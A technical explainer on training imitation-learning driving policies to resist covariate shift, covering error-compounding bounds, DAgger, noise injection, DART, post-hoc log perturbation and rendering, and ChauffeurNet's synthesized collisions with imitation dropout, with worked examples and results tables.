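# Perturbations and generated collisions for training robust imitation-learning driving policies

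## Why a driving policy trained by imitation fails in rare situations

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert. In driving, each recording pairs what the car's sensors picked up with what the driver did. Training on many such pairs produces a policy, which is a function from observations to a planned path, or directly to steering and acceleration. *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) names ALVINN as the first such system, a three-layer neural network that followed roads using a front camera in the late 1980s. Human driving is easy to record in bulk, and nobody has to write down the rules of driving well. But careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain almost no near-crashes or recoveries from error. Engineers therefore create the missing cases by disturbing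 recorded driving or simulating traffic that makes the policy crash, and then train on the result.

Suppose a policy has learned only from drivers who kept to the middle of the lane. The ego vehicle (the car the policy drives) is travelling at 15 metres per second when its heading strays by one degree. It drifts sideways at about 26 centimetres per second, so after two seconds it is half a metre from the lane centre. No driver in the recordings was ever there, so the policy has no example of how to get back. It may still guess well, but if it guesses badly, the offset grows, the camera view looks even less like the recordings, and the next guess is likely to be worse. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, saw this problem early on, when his car would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover.

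### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on the recorded pairs. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write it as follows. Given observations oᵢ and expert actions aᵢ, choose the parameters θ of a function F to

minimize Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ),

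where the loss ℓ is, for example, the squared difference between predicted and recorded steering plus a weighted squared difference in acceleration.

Standard supervised learning treats each pair as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Driving breaks that assumption, because each action helps to determine the next observation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines covariate shift as a mismatch between the data a model meets in training and the data it meets in deployment. Here the mismatch lies between the situations in the expert's recordings and those the policy reaches when it drives. Laskey and colleagues split the policy's error at the wheel into two terms:

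error on its own states = error on the expert's states + (error on its own states − error on the expert's states).

Behaviour cloning minimizes the first term. The second term, in brackets, is the covariate shift, which the training objective does not include. A policy can therefore fit the recordings almost perfectly and still have a large covariate shift.

### Testing on recordings and testing at the wheel

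An open-loop test compares the policy's predictions with a recording, which doesn't change in response to them. Only a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions determine what happens next, can expose covariate shift.

Research in this area often uses five datasets and simulators. nuScenes contains a thousand twenty-second scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with cameras, lidar and radar. nuPlan combines more than a thousand hours of recorded driving with a simulator in which a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, can drive in closed loop. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan made from one recorded frame. Its second version also scores a plan made from views rendered in advance, near where the human driver was four seconds after that frame. CARLA is an open-source simulator of three-dimensional towns, with traffic and pedestrians, in which a policy can train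 and drive. MetaDrive is a lighter open-source simulator that assembles road layouts automatically and can import recorded traffic.

Even recent models do much worse in closed loop than on NAVSIM. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in closed loop on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real roads from driving logs. The models passed between 9 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the simulator. On NAVSIM's turns, their plans succeeded 86 to 95 per cent of the time, even under a stricter rule. NAVSIM did not reveal the problem because it never starts a model from a position that the model's own errors produced.

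A model can have better open-loop scores and still drive worse. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to closed-loop driving. Of its variants, the one trained longer on recordings had the lowest open-loop error but added the most scenes scored zero for an at-fault failure. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a model trained without perturbed data likewise had better open-loop scores than the full model but drove worse.

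### How fast errors can compound

How bad can drift get? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic answer. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured on states that the *expert* visits. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of the policy and J(π*) for the expert's. Then

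J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and in the worst case that mistake spoils all the remaining steps, up to T of them. The bound is tight, since in some problems the extra cost does grow with T².

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed what changes if the policy has a small error on the states that it reaches *itself*. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

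J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

At an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10. The linear bound, with u set to 1, allows 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, the bounds are 1,000 and 1. The highest possible cost over 1,000 steps is also 1,000, so the quadratic bound no longer excludes any outcome. Both bounds are upper limits, and the actual extra cost may be lower. The comparison also slightly favors the linear bound, because its ε is the error rate on the states the learner reaches, where 0.001 is harder to achieve than on the expert's states.

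The usefulness of this bound depends on u. The value of u stays small when an expert could undo the mistake within a few steps, as a competent driver can after drifting half a metre on an empty road. It can be large when the mistake leaves the car across the path of a lorry. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the linear bound then offers no improvement.

Both results count an action as either right or wrong, which suits discrete actions better than continuous ones such as steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that a learner cannot reduce this error when actions are real numbers. They construct control problems with stable dynamics and a smooth, deterministic expert. In these problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert data alone has an execution error that grows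 exponentially with T relative to the best achievable error on the expert's states. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth. Plain behaviour cloning can too if the expert's data cover the possible states widely enough, which is a theoretical argument for recording an expert under disturbance.

On real road layouts, errors seem to grow less than in the worst case. Gao and colleagues started models half a metre to one side of the recorded path, 25 metres before a junction. By the junction entry, the models had removed between half and four fifths of the offset. Errors also built up on straight road, but the models mostly steered back there. They failed to correct a heading error of a few degrees inside the junction. A policy can therefore often recover from the half-metre drift in the opening example and still leave the road at the next bend.

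### DAgger, and why it is hard to run on a road

The linear bound requires a policy that rarely errs in the states it reaches itself, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a way to train one, called Dataset Aggregation (DAgger). DAgger first clones the expert from recordings. The cloned policy then drives while the system logs every state it reaches, and the expert labels each state with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the combined dataset, and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can make some of the control decisions, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the dataset with situations that later policies never encounter. DAgger finally selects the policy that performs best on validation.

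After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the guarantee is the linear bound plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy over all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited driving in each round. Deep networks do not meet the first condition, so the theorem motivates the approach for modern driving policies but does not guarantee the bound.

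The labelling step is the obstacle on public roads. To collect a label for a car drifting towards oncoming traffic, someone has to let that happen. A safety driver who takes the wheel in time cuts off the sequence that needed to be recorded, while one who holds back must report how he would steer without actually steering. Laskey and colleagues list the drawbacks as tedium for the human, danger to the machine and the computation needed for repeated retraining. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) adds that manual labelling limits how far the method can scale. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai call this kind of learning costly and impractical in the real world, and do it in simulation.

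Letting the policy drive in a simulator avoids the danger of doing so on real roads, and labelling the states it reaches automatically spares people tedious work. In one of their three simulators, Gao and colleagues let a policy based on openpilot's lane-keeping model drive by itself, and labelled each state it reached with a path back to the line the human driver had followed. The share of turns it passed in that simulator rose from 51 to 76 per cent. This stage of training also added a rule-based speed controller, so they removed each addition separately to measure its effect. Removing the controller barely changed the pass rate on turns. When they left out the samples from the policy's own driving, the pass rate fell by 9, 14 and 15 percentage points on the three benchmarks, two of which were not used in training.

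### Dangerous traffic is a separate shortage

DAgger and its relatives deal with errors that the policy makes. They do much less about errors that other people make.

Even a policy that holds the lane centre perfectly can again face a situation that the expert data barely contain, such as a van swerving into it from the next lane. Letting the policy drive for longer hardly helps, because the loop can only label situations that occur in traffic, and ordinary traffic produces very few of this kind. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) notes that human drivers cover hundreds of thousands of miles before they see a traffic incident. A bigger archive of ordinary driving does not solve the problem either. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes real driving as a few simple behaviours plus a long tail of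 complicated reactions to rare events. As an archive grows, examples of the simple behaviours can accumulate faster than examples from the tail, and in the paper's CARLA tests performance sometimes fell with more data.

The measured failures also divide into those that involve only the ego vehicle and those that involve other traffic. In about nine of ten failed turns in the LaWanle tests, the car left the road, stalled or never took the turn, without hitting another vehicle. Gao and colleagues cite two sets of results from tests in which the danger came from traffic. In the first, two well-known learned models, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89 and 93 per cent of runs when a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle threatened a collision. In the second, which covered 28 kinds of safety-critical event, the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62 per cent of cases and a rule-based planner in 81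 per cent. The second set is more informative because it shows that many of the events were survivable.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

One remedy for both shortages is to change the recorded situation on purpose. Such a change is a perturbation, and it can act on three things.

A perturbation can act on the ego vehicle's path, for instance by pushing the car sideways or rotating it. It can also act on other road users. HUGSIM, one of the simulators behind LaWanle, inserts vehicles into most of its scenarios, and in a quarter of them steers one at the ego vehicle. A perturbation can also change what the policy observes without changing the world itself. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues randomly altered the contrast and brightness of camera images, blurred them and blanked out small rectangles. Gao and colleagues shifted the navigation route in their policy's input by up to three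 metres.

The type of perturbation determines whether the training label has to change. Blurring the image doesn't change the right action, so the recorded action can still be the label. Displacing the car requires a new label, but an easy one to produce, since the car only needs a path back to the lane. If a van is made to swerve, the right action may be to brake hard or escape into another lane, and the recording doesn't show which because no van swerved in it.

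Perturbations also differ in how somebody picks them. Let Δ be the set of allowed perturbations, say all rotations of up to four degrees, and let L(π, δ) be the loss or the collision risk of policy π under perturbation δ. A random perturbation is a draw from Δ according to some fixed distribution, chosen without regard to the policy's weaknesses. A worst-case perturbation is the member of Δ that hurts this particular policy most:

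δ* = arg max L(π, δ), over all δ in Δ.

In the LaWanle experiments, the model WA-JEPA passed 44 turns from every starting position. A four-degree rotation towards the outside of the turn, applied at the junction entry, made it fail 14 of them, while the same rotation towards the inside caused no failures. Choosing between the two directions with equal probability would therefore cause 7 failures on average (16 per cent), compared with 14 (32 per cent) in the worst case. For another model, garage, the harmful direction was towards the inside. The worst case depends on both the policy and the set of possible perturbations, so it can change whenever the policy changes, which is why training against it is a min-max problem.

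Finding the maximum by trying every candidate is impractical in traffic. Ten cars, each with its own steering and acceleration, at ten steps per second for four seconds, make 800 numbers to choose. In practice, an optimizer adjusts the path of a simulated road user, called the adversary, until the ego vehicle fails. This finds a bad case but doesn't prove that it is the worst. The maximum also depends on what the set Δ permits. If Δ includes a lorry that suddenly appears two metres ahead of the bumper, the maximum is a crash that no driver could have avoided, and a policy can learn nothing useful about steering from it.

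## Disturbing the expert's own driving to teach recovery

An expert who never strays from the lane centre can still demonstrate recoveries if something pushes the car off course. In noise injection, a computer adds a disturbance to the steering command while the expert drives. The car drifts, the expert steers back, and the recording includes the recovery, which ordinary driving data lack.

The car executes the sum of the expert's command and the disturbance, but the training label is the expert's command alone. A policy trained on the sum would learn to swerve as well as to recover. Unlike DAgger, noise injection never lets a half-trained policy drive the car, and the expert corrects a drift as it happens instead of labelling it afterwards.

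### A steering impulse that resembles drift

Codevilla and colleagues fitted two extra cameras, each rotated 30 degrees to one side, and used their images as the views of a car pointing the wrong way, with the steering label adjusted to match. Policies trained on these images still did not recover reliably, so in 2017 the team also added noise to the expert's steering. Noise that changes independently at every time step tends to cancel out before the car has moved far, and the team therefore used noise that lasts long enough to cause a gradual drift.

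In their 2019 study of behaviour cloning, Codevilla and colleagues give the formula for such a disturbance, a triangular impulse added to the steering:

s(t) = σγ · max(0, 1 − |2(t − t₀)/τ − 1|).

The impulse starts at time t₀, rises linearly to its peak γ halfway through its duration τ, and falls linearly back to zero at t₀ + τ. Its direction is set by the sign σ, which is +1 or −1 and was chosen at random. In each second of driving, a new impulse started with probability 0.1. Its duration was uniform between 0.5 and 2 seconds, and its peak γ was always 0.15. If 1 means full lock, as in the 2017 study, a one-second impulse peaks at 15 per cent of full lock after half a second.

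The driver in the 2019 study was a privileged expert, a rule-based program that reads the true state of the simulated traffic and supplies the training labels. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns. It kept to the lane centre and never changed lanes or overtook, so every recovery it demonstrated led back to the centre.

In their 2017 study, Codevilla and colleagues trained a policy on two hours of human driving in simulation, about 12 minutes of which had injected noise. The policy completed 88 per cent of test routes in the town where it had trained and 64 per cent in a new town. Without the noisy data, it completed 56 and 22 per cent. They repeated the comparison on a one-fifth-scale truck in a real residential area. Averaged over three runs, the truck needed 0.67 interventions per run with the noisy data and 8.67 without. It missed none of its turns with the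 noisy data and 24 per cent without.

However, Codevilla and colleagues report that driving against strong noise to collect the data was exhausting. On a public road, the drift would also endanger other people.

### DART: fitting the noise to the policy's errors

The disturbance must be strong enough for the data to include recoveries from drifts as large as the policy's own, but not so strong that the expert spends the session correcting errors the policy would never make. Laskey and colleagues designed DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) to set the noise based on the trained policy's errors.

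Their derivation starts from a bound on covariate shift. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over T steps. Let J be the total difference between the policy's actions and the expert's along a trajectory, scaled so that each step adds between 0 and 1. Then

|E[J on the noisy expert's trajectories] − E[J on the policy's trajectories]| ≤ T √(½ KL).

The left side is the covariate shift, measured against an expert who drives under noise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy's trajectory distribution from the noisy expert's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when the policy does something that the noisy expert never does. The bound holds because the averages of a quantity between 0 and T under two distributions differ by at most T times the total variation distance between them, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(½ KL).

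An undisturbed, deterministic expert never makes the policy's mistakes, so for plain behaviour cloning the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Laskey and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise makes the divergence finite, because every action then has some chance of occurring. This guarantee is weak because it holds for Gaussian noise of almost any size. The shift can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2. The bound is useful in practice because it gives DART a quantity to minimize.

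Minimizing the divergence means choosing the noise under which the policy's actions would be most likely. For Gaussian noise centred on the expert's action, the best covariance matrix is the average product of the policy's errors:

Σ̂ = average over time steps of (π(x) − π*(x))(π(x) − π*(x))ᵀ,

where π(x) is the policy's action in state x and π*(x) the expert's. Suppose steering is the only action and the policy's errors at four steps are 0.02, −0.04, 0.04 and −0.02. The average squared error is 0.001, so the steering noise gets a standard deviation of about 0.03. With both steering and acceleration, Σ̂ also captures whether the two errors tend to occur together.

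Ideally, DART would measure these errors on the states that the final policy reaches, but that policy doesn't exist until the data are complete. DART therefore works in rounds. The expert gives a batch of demonstrations under the current noise, and the policy trains on all the demonstrations so far. DART then compares the policy's actions with the expert's and computes Σ̂. Before the next batch, it rescales the matrix:

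Σ = α Σ̂ / (T tr Σ̂).

The trace, tr Σ̂, is the expected squared error per step, and α is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over T steps. The rescaling is useful because the policy's errors are usually smaller on the expert's states than when the policy itself is driving.

The best-known result comes from robot grasping, not driving. A Toyota robot had to push household objects aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people trained it, each giving 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more with each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49 per cent of trials, and DART in 79 per cent when α was three times the measured error. The paper reports this 30-point difference as a relative improvement of 62 per cent. Doubling α lowered success to 72 per cent, possibly because the noise was too strong for the demonstrators.

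In four simulated locomotion tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the most complex, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80 per cent less than the demonstrator. When Laskey and colleagues replaced the fitted covariance with random ones, these did as well as DART if their overall size was right, but could do much worse if it was too large or too small. In these tasks, the size of the noise therefore mattered more than its direction, and DART's main benefit was finding the right size without trial and error.

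*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) applies the same idea without further demonstrations. It generates recovery trajectories around the existing demonstrations, targeting the states that the policy's measured errors would probably lead to. This calibration replaced a sweep over noise levels, but the resulting policies performed only as well as those trained with the best noise level from the sweep.

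DART has no advantage if the policy can reproduce the expert perfectly and has enough data to do so. Its theory also assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of a tired human.

DART prepares a policy for its typical mistakes rather than the worst case. Its noise matches the average size of the policy's errors, regardless of their consequences, so an error that ends in a crash counts no more than an equally large one on an empty road. The noise is also symmetric. A policy that always steers 0.03 too far left gets the same noise as one that errs by 0.03 in either direction, although only the first needs extra practice on one side. A worst-case search would concentrate on the harmful direction.

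### Displacing the car after the recording

Most existing driving data were recorded without injected noise, so the alternative is to edit the log afterwards. A program might move the ego vehicle half a metre sideways or turn it by a few degrees, and the policy trains from the new position. *ChauffeurNet* made this practice common. Editing the log is easy when the policy's input is a map with a list of surrounding objects, because moving the car only changes some coordinates.

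The label can then be a newly computed path that leads smoothly from the displaced position back to the expert's path, or the expert's path itself, unchanged. The unchanged path also teaches recovery, because policies of this kind plan in coordinates centred on the car. If the perturbation shifts the car half a metre to the left, the expert's path lies half a metre to its right, so the label contains the correction. The recorded steering would not teach recovery to a policy that outputs steering directly, since repeating it would keep the car beside the original path.

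Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, compared the two options on nuPlan. While developing their final model, PlanTF, they trained several versions of a planner that differed in the information they received about the ego vehicle's own motion. Each version drove 280 scenarios of 15 seconds in closed loop and received a score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, progress, comfort and other measures. The table gives the scores when other vehicles replay their recorded paths. "Re-centred" means that the program recalculated all coordinates relative to the displaced car.

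| What the planner knows about its own motion | No change | Displaced | Displaced and re-centred | Displaced, re-centred, new return path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past two seconds of motion | 65.8 | not reported | not reported | 65.1 |
| Position and heading | 71.9 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| Position, heading, speed, acceleration | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| The same plus steering, with random inputs hidden in training | 77.3 | 77.7 | 86.5 | 83.0 |

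Displacement helped two of the four versions a great deal, but only with re-centring. When the planner drives, its own car is always at the origin of its coordinates, but without re-centring, the displaced car is slightly away from the origin in training. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training inputs need to stay close to those at test time.

No form of augmentation made a substantial difference for the versions that received their past motion or their speed and acceleration as input. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these planners extrapolate from their own motion instead of responding to the road. If so, training them on more road positions does little, because they have learned to rely on the wrong cue. Randomly hiding the motion inputs during training forced the last version to use the road, and displacement then raised its score by nine points.

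For the two versions that benefited, the new return path did worse than the expert's original path, by 4.6 and 3.5 points. It also did worse when the other vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an optimizer's path differs from an expert's, so the planner learns a different driving style. The original path keeps the expert's style, and the controller that follows the plan can smooth out a small initial jump. They did not test this explanation separately. It also depends on the displacement being small, because a controller cannot smooth out a jump into the next lane.

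### Building new paths from human ones

Mirkhani, Khamidehi and Rezaee (2024) criticize random perturbation because it can depart from expert behaviour. In *Augmenting Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios while Preserving Similarity to Expert Trajectories*, they instead assemble new paths from human ones. Their method compresses three-second stretches of driving with a neural network and groups similar ones, such as lane changes or stops at a junction. It then takes two paths from the same group and rotates and scales one so that its ends meet those of the other, which puts a human-shaped path in a new place. The method keeps the new path only if the two original paths had similar positions and speeds and the new one hits nobody.

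Mirkhani and colleagues tested the method in closed loop on hand-picked difficult scenarios, with replayed traffic and three training runs per setting. The collision rate fell from 75.4 to 68.0 per cent of scenarios on congested German motorways, and from 40.3 to 36.7 per cent at German junctions. The standard deviations between runs were 4 to 6 points, so the motorway improvement is modest and the junction improvement could be due to chance. Conventional oversampling of the same rare manoeuvres raised the motorway collision rate to 86.5 per cent, so rare manoeuvres seem to help only if they come with new variety.

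A weakness of this approach is that a transplanted path can include a manoeuvre that has no reason in its new scene. If the original driver braked for a lorry, for example, the path carries the braking into a scene that may contain no lorry. The checks compare positions and speeds and rule out collisions, but they do not test whether the manoeuvre still has a reason. The original drivers were also not necessarily recovering from errors, so the new paths probably contribute more to variety than to teaching recovery.

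### Rendering the view from the displaced car

If a policy drives from camera images, moving the car in the log also requires new images, because no camera recorded the view from the new position. *RAP* (2025) adds sideways and lengthwise offsets and random noise to the recorded ego path, then renders simple 3D graphics of what the car would have seen. This takes little compute, but the graphics omit much of what a real image contains.

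To produce realistic images, *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted to the original images. The program can then render the scene from nearby viewpoints where no camera had been. It can also move vehicles, because they are separate objects in the reconstruction.

Each training example covers two consecutive four-second periods. In the first, the program replaces the ego vehicle's recorded path with one from a library of 16,384 human-like paths. The new path can finish as much as 20 metres ahead of or behind the recorded position, 2 metres to the side, and 20 degrees off the recorded heading. Surrounding cars adjust their speed to the ego vehicle using a car-following rule. In the second period, a substitute expert drives on from the displaced position, and its path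 becomes the label. The disturbed path serves only as the ego vehicle's history, much as noise injection discards the disturbance. The program drops any example that leads to a collision or leaves the road, then renders the camera views for the rest.

Tian and colleagues compared two substitute experts. One searches about 103,000 recorded human paths for the one that best fits the displaced car's speed and heading and ends where the human driver did. The other is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that uses the true positions of all vehicles and need not return to the recorded path. From the same 100,000 real scenes, the path search produced 147,000 usable examples and PDM-Closed produced 237,000.

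The tests used the second version of NAVSIM. Its score multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights by an average of progress, comfort and similar measures. On navhard, a set of difficult scenes, all four models improved when they trained on a mixture of real and simulated data:

| Model | navhard, real data only | With human-path expert | With rule-based expert |
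|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

GTRS-Dense scores a fixed list of candidate paths, so it can also learn from the scores of simulated examples alone, with no expert path. This gave the best single-model results, 46.9 and 48.0. On navtest, which has more than 12,000 ordinary real scenes, the best version of each model gained 0.8 to 2.9 points.

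Tian and colleagues describe both benchmarks as closed-loop, but neither lets the policy drive continuously. The second stage of navhard starts from displaced positions and also uses images rendered with Gaussian splatting. A model trained on such images may do better partly because it has got used to their flaws. All four models gained more in the second stage (5.6 to 7.6 points) than in the first (0.8 to 5.3 points), where the images are real. This fits that explanation and the intended one, that the models have learned to recover from displaced positions, equally well. The navtest gains cannot come from familiarity with rendered images, but they are smaller. The program also used the benchmark's own measures to select training examples, which further complicates interpreting the gains.

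The simulated data was more useful when traffic reacted to the ego vehicle. Training on 120,000 examples with reactive traffic gave better scores than training on 141,000 without it. Image quality also mattered, as training on examples from poorer reconstructions gave scores up to 1.6 points lower than training on the same number from better ones.

### Recoveries that no expert would drive

Noise injection with a human driver records a real person correcting a real drift. Every later method has to generate the correction, and a policy copies the oddities of a generated path as readily as the recovery itself. The loss from fitted return paths in the PlanTF experiments is one sign of this, and SimScale's sub-scores are another. In navhard's second stage, DiffusionDrive's extended comfort score fell from 72.8 to 31.9 after training with the rule-based expert, which itself scored 25.4. Training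 with the human-path expert also lowered the score, to 46.8, perhaps because a borrowed path only roughly fits the displaced car. On ordinary scenes, comfort hardly changed.

Generating many recoveries for one scene can also produce conflicting labels. From the same position, one label may lead back behind a slower car and another past it. LTF outputs a single path, so it tends to average the two and may drive toward the back of the slower car. Its score stopped rising and then fell once there were as many simulated examples as real ones. DiffusionDrive, which can represent several distinct paths, kept improving.

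Yet every model got a higher overall navhard score with the less human-like expert. This result seems to differ from PlanTF's because the two studies tested different situations. Cheng and colleagues made small displacements, from which the expert's path was still easy to rejoin, so a new path could add little except its own peculiarities. In SimScale the car may be 20 metres from where the human was, among vehicles that have since reacted to it. Rejoining the human's path may then be a poor decision, which gives an advantage to a planner that can choose another route. NAVSIM's score also rewards safe progress more than resemblance to a human. The evidence therefore favours keeping the expert's path after small errors and using a planner that can choose a new one after large errors, although the resulting driving is somewhat less comfortable.

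SimScale's filters also limit what a policy can learn from it. They remove every disturbed path that ends in a collision and every example in which the substitute expert fails to find a safe way out. The policy therefore trains on near misses that a planner has already solved, but not on crashes.

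## Teaching a policy from synthesized collisions and road departures

Suppose a program moves the ego vehicle half a metre towards a row of parked cars and computes a smooth path back to the lane centre. That path may clip the corner of a parked car. SimScale's filters would drop this example, and a policy trained on it with behaviour cloning would learn to hit parked cars. But the example also includes a place where the car must not be, close to where an expert drove, and ordinary recordings lack this information. Training can use it only if the path is labelled as bad.

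*ChauffeurNet*, by Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of the self-driving company Waymo, teaches a policy from synthesized collisions and road departures by adding penalties for both to the imitation objective. More recent methods train a network to score good and bad paths, or to correct bad ones.

### How ChauffeurNet perturbs a path

The policy receives drawn pictures of the car's surroundings instead of camera images. A separate perception system detects other road users, and a program draws them as boxes on a top-down picture covering 80 metres square at 20 centimetres per pixel. Other pictures show the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, intended route and the car's own past positions. The network uses these pictures to predict ten positions for the car over the next two seconds, and a controller converts them into steering and acceleration.

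The training data came from about 60 days of continuous driving, or roughly 26 million examples. Despite that much data, a policy trained by plain imitation would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, even though there was room to pass.

To create a perturbed example, the program takes a recorded stretch of driving whose midpoint is the car's current position. It keeps the start and end fixed, shifts the midpoint by a random amount of up to 0.5 metres along each axis, and turns the car's heading by up to 60 degrees. It then fits a smooth path through the three points. The first half of the new path, where the car strays, becomes its history, and the second half, where it returns, becomes the label.

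The program discards paths that bend too sharply for a car to follow, but it deliberately keeps paths that hit other road users or leave the road. Perturbed examples get one tenth the weight of real ones so that the policy does not learn a tendency to drive this way.

### Penalties for overlap

For each future step k, the network also outputs a map Bₖ(x, y), the probability that the ego vehicle will cover each pixel. The log supplies a second map, Oₖ(x, y), which is 1 wherever another road user was at that moment and 0 elsewhere. A third map, R(x, y), is 1 on the road and 0 off it. For a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high, the two penalties are

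collision loss = (1/WH) Σ Bₖ(x, y) · Oₖ(x, y),

on-road loss = (1/WH) Σ Bₖ(x, y) · (1 − R(x, y)),

with both sums running over all pixels. Here is an invented example with only eight cells, showing the predicted probabilities at one future step:

| | Verge | Left of lane | Right of lane | Parking bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further ahead | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Nearer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A parked car fills the further cell of the parking bay, so the collision loss is 0.4/8 = 0.05. Only the verge is off the road, so the on-road loss is zero. If the network moves its prediction to the left, the value in the parked car's cell might fall from 0.4 to 0 while the value in the further verge cell rises to 0.1. The collision loss would then be zero and the on-road loss 0.1/8 = 0.0125, reducing the total from 0.05 to 0.0125.

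Neither formula needs a correct path. The collision loss pushes probability out of the parked car's cell, and the other losses determine where it goes. One of these, the geometry loss, penalizes any part of the predicted car that lies outside a car-wide band along the target path, regardless of speed. In a perturbed example the target is the perturbed path, so this loss still favours the route that leads to the crash, although it allows the car to stop before the crash.

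On ordinary recordings, the collision loss soon has little effect. Early in training, the network's poor predictions sometimes overlap with other vehicles, and the loss corrects them. But the expert never hits anything, so once the predictions stay close to the expert's path, there is almost no overlap left to penalize. Perturbed paths that end in collisions keep the loss active throughout training, because the imitation loss keeps pulling the predicted path into an obstacle, such as a parked car, while the collision loss pushes it out.

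### Imitation dropout

That conflict needs settling, because a policy that gives in to the imitation loss will copy the crash. Bansal and colleagues write the total loss as

L = w_imit · (imitation losses) + w_env · (environment losses).

The imitation losses compare the predicted position, heading, speed and outline of the car with the target. The environment losses include the three overlap penalties and the losses for two side tasks: predicting where other road users will go and which areas are road.

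Imitation dropout sets the imitation weight, w_imit, to 0 for a randomly chosen half of the examples and to 1 for the others. When the weight is 0 for a colliding path, the network no longer has to match that path's positions and speeds, but the loss still penalizes the overlap.

The obvious alternative to dropout is to set w_imit to 0.5 for every example. If w_env stays the same, the two schemes have the same average loss and therefore the same average gradient. Any advantage of dropout must then come from the randomness it adds to training.

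### What each ingredient added

*ChauffeurNet* compares five models, M0 to M4. Training hides the car's own motion from all five in half of the examples, a technique also used in the PlanTF experiments. Otherwise, a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down.

All five models handled simple closed-loop tests such as red lights, stop signs and following a lane. The harder tests had 20 variations each. In one, a car parked at one of four locations partly blocked the way, and the ego vehicle started at one of five speeds. In another, the ego vehicle approached a bend off-centre and at the wrong angle.

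| Model | Training | Runs that hit the parked car | Recoveries before the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only | about half | none |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed paths | about half | about half |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | about half | about half |
| M3 | M2 with w_imit = 0.5 | about half | all |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 10% | all |

Training on perturbed paths alone taught the policy to recover at low speeds, as noise injection does. Adding the environment losses at full imitation weight improved neither recovery nor avoidance of the parked car. Only the models with reduced imitation recovered at higher speeds, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the greater relative weight of the other losses. The policy needed all the ingredients together to avoid the parked car. M4's 10 per cent crash rate amounts to two crashes, and a perfect driver might have crashed in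 those runs too, since some variations began too fast for the car to swerve in time.

The third test put a slower car ahead on a straight road. Some models braked to a standstill and stayed there, and most could not stop in time when the difference in speed was largest. M3 did better than M4 in these extreme cases. M4 twice tried to pass the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road.

The evidence for dropout over a constant lower weight is therefore mixed. Dropout did clearly better in one test and worse, by a smaller margin, in another. Each test had 20 variations, and the two methods have the same average objective, so the objective doesn't explain either difference. The evidence for weakening imitation in some form is stronger, because both M3 and M4 recovered in every run before the bend. Bansal and colleagues chose M4 for their drives on a real car and list alternatives to imitation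 dropout for future investigation.

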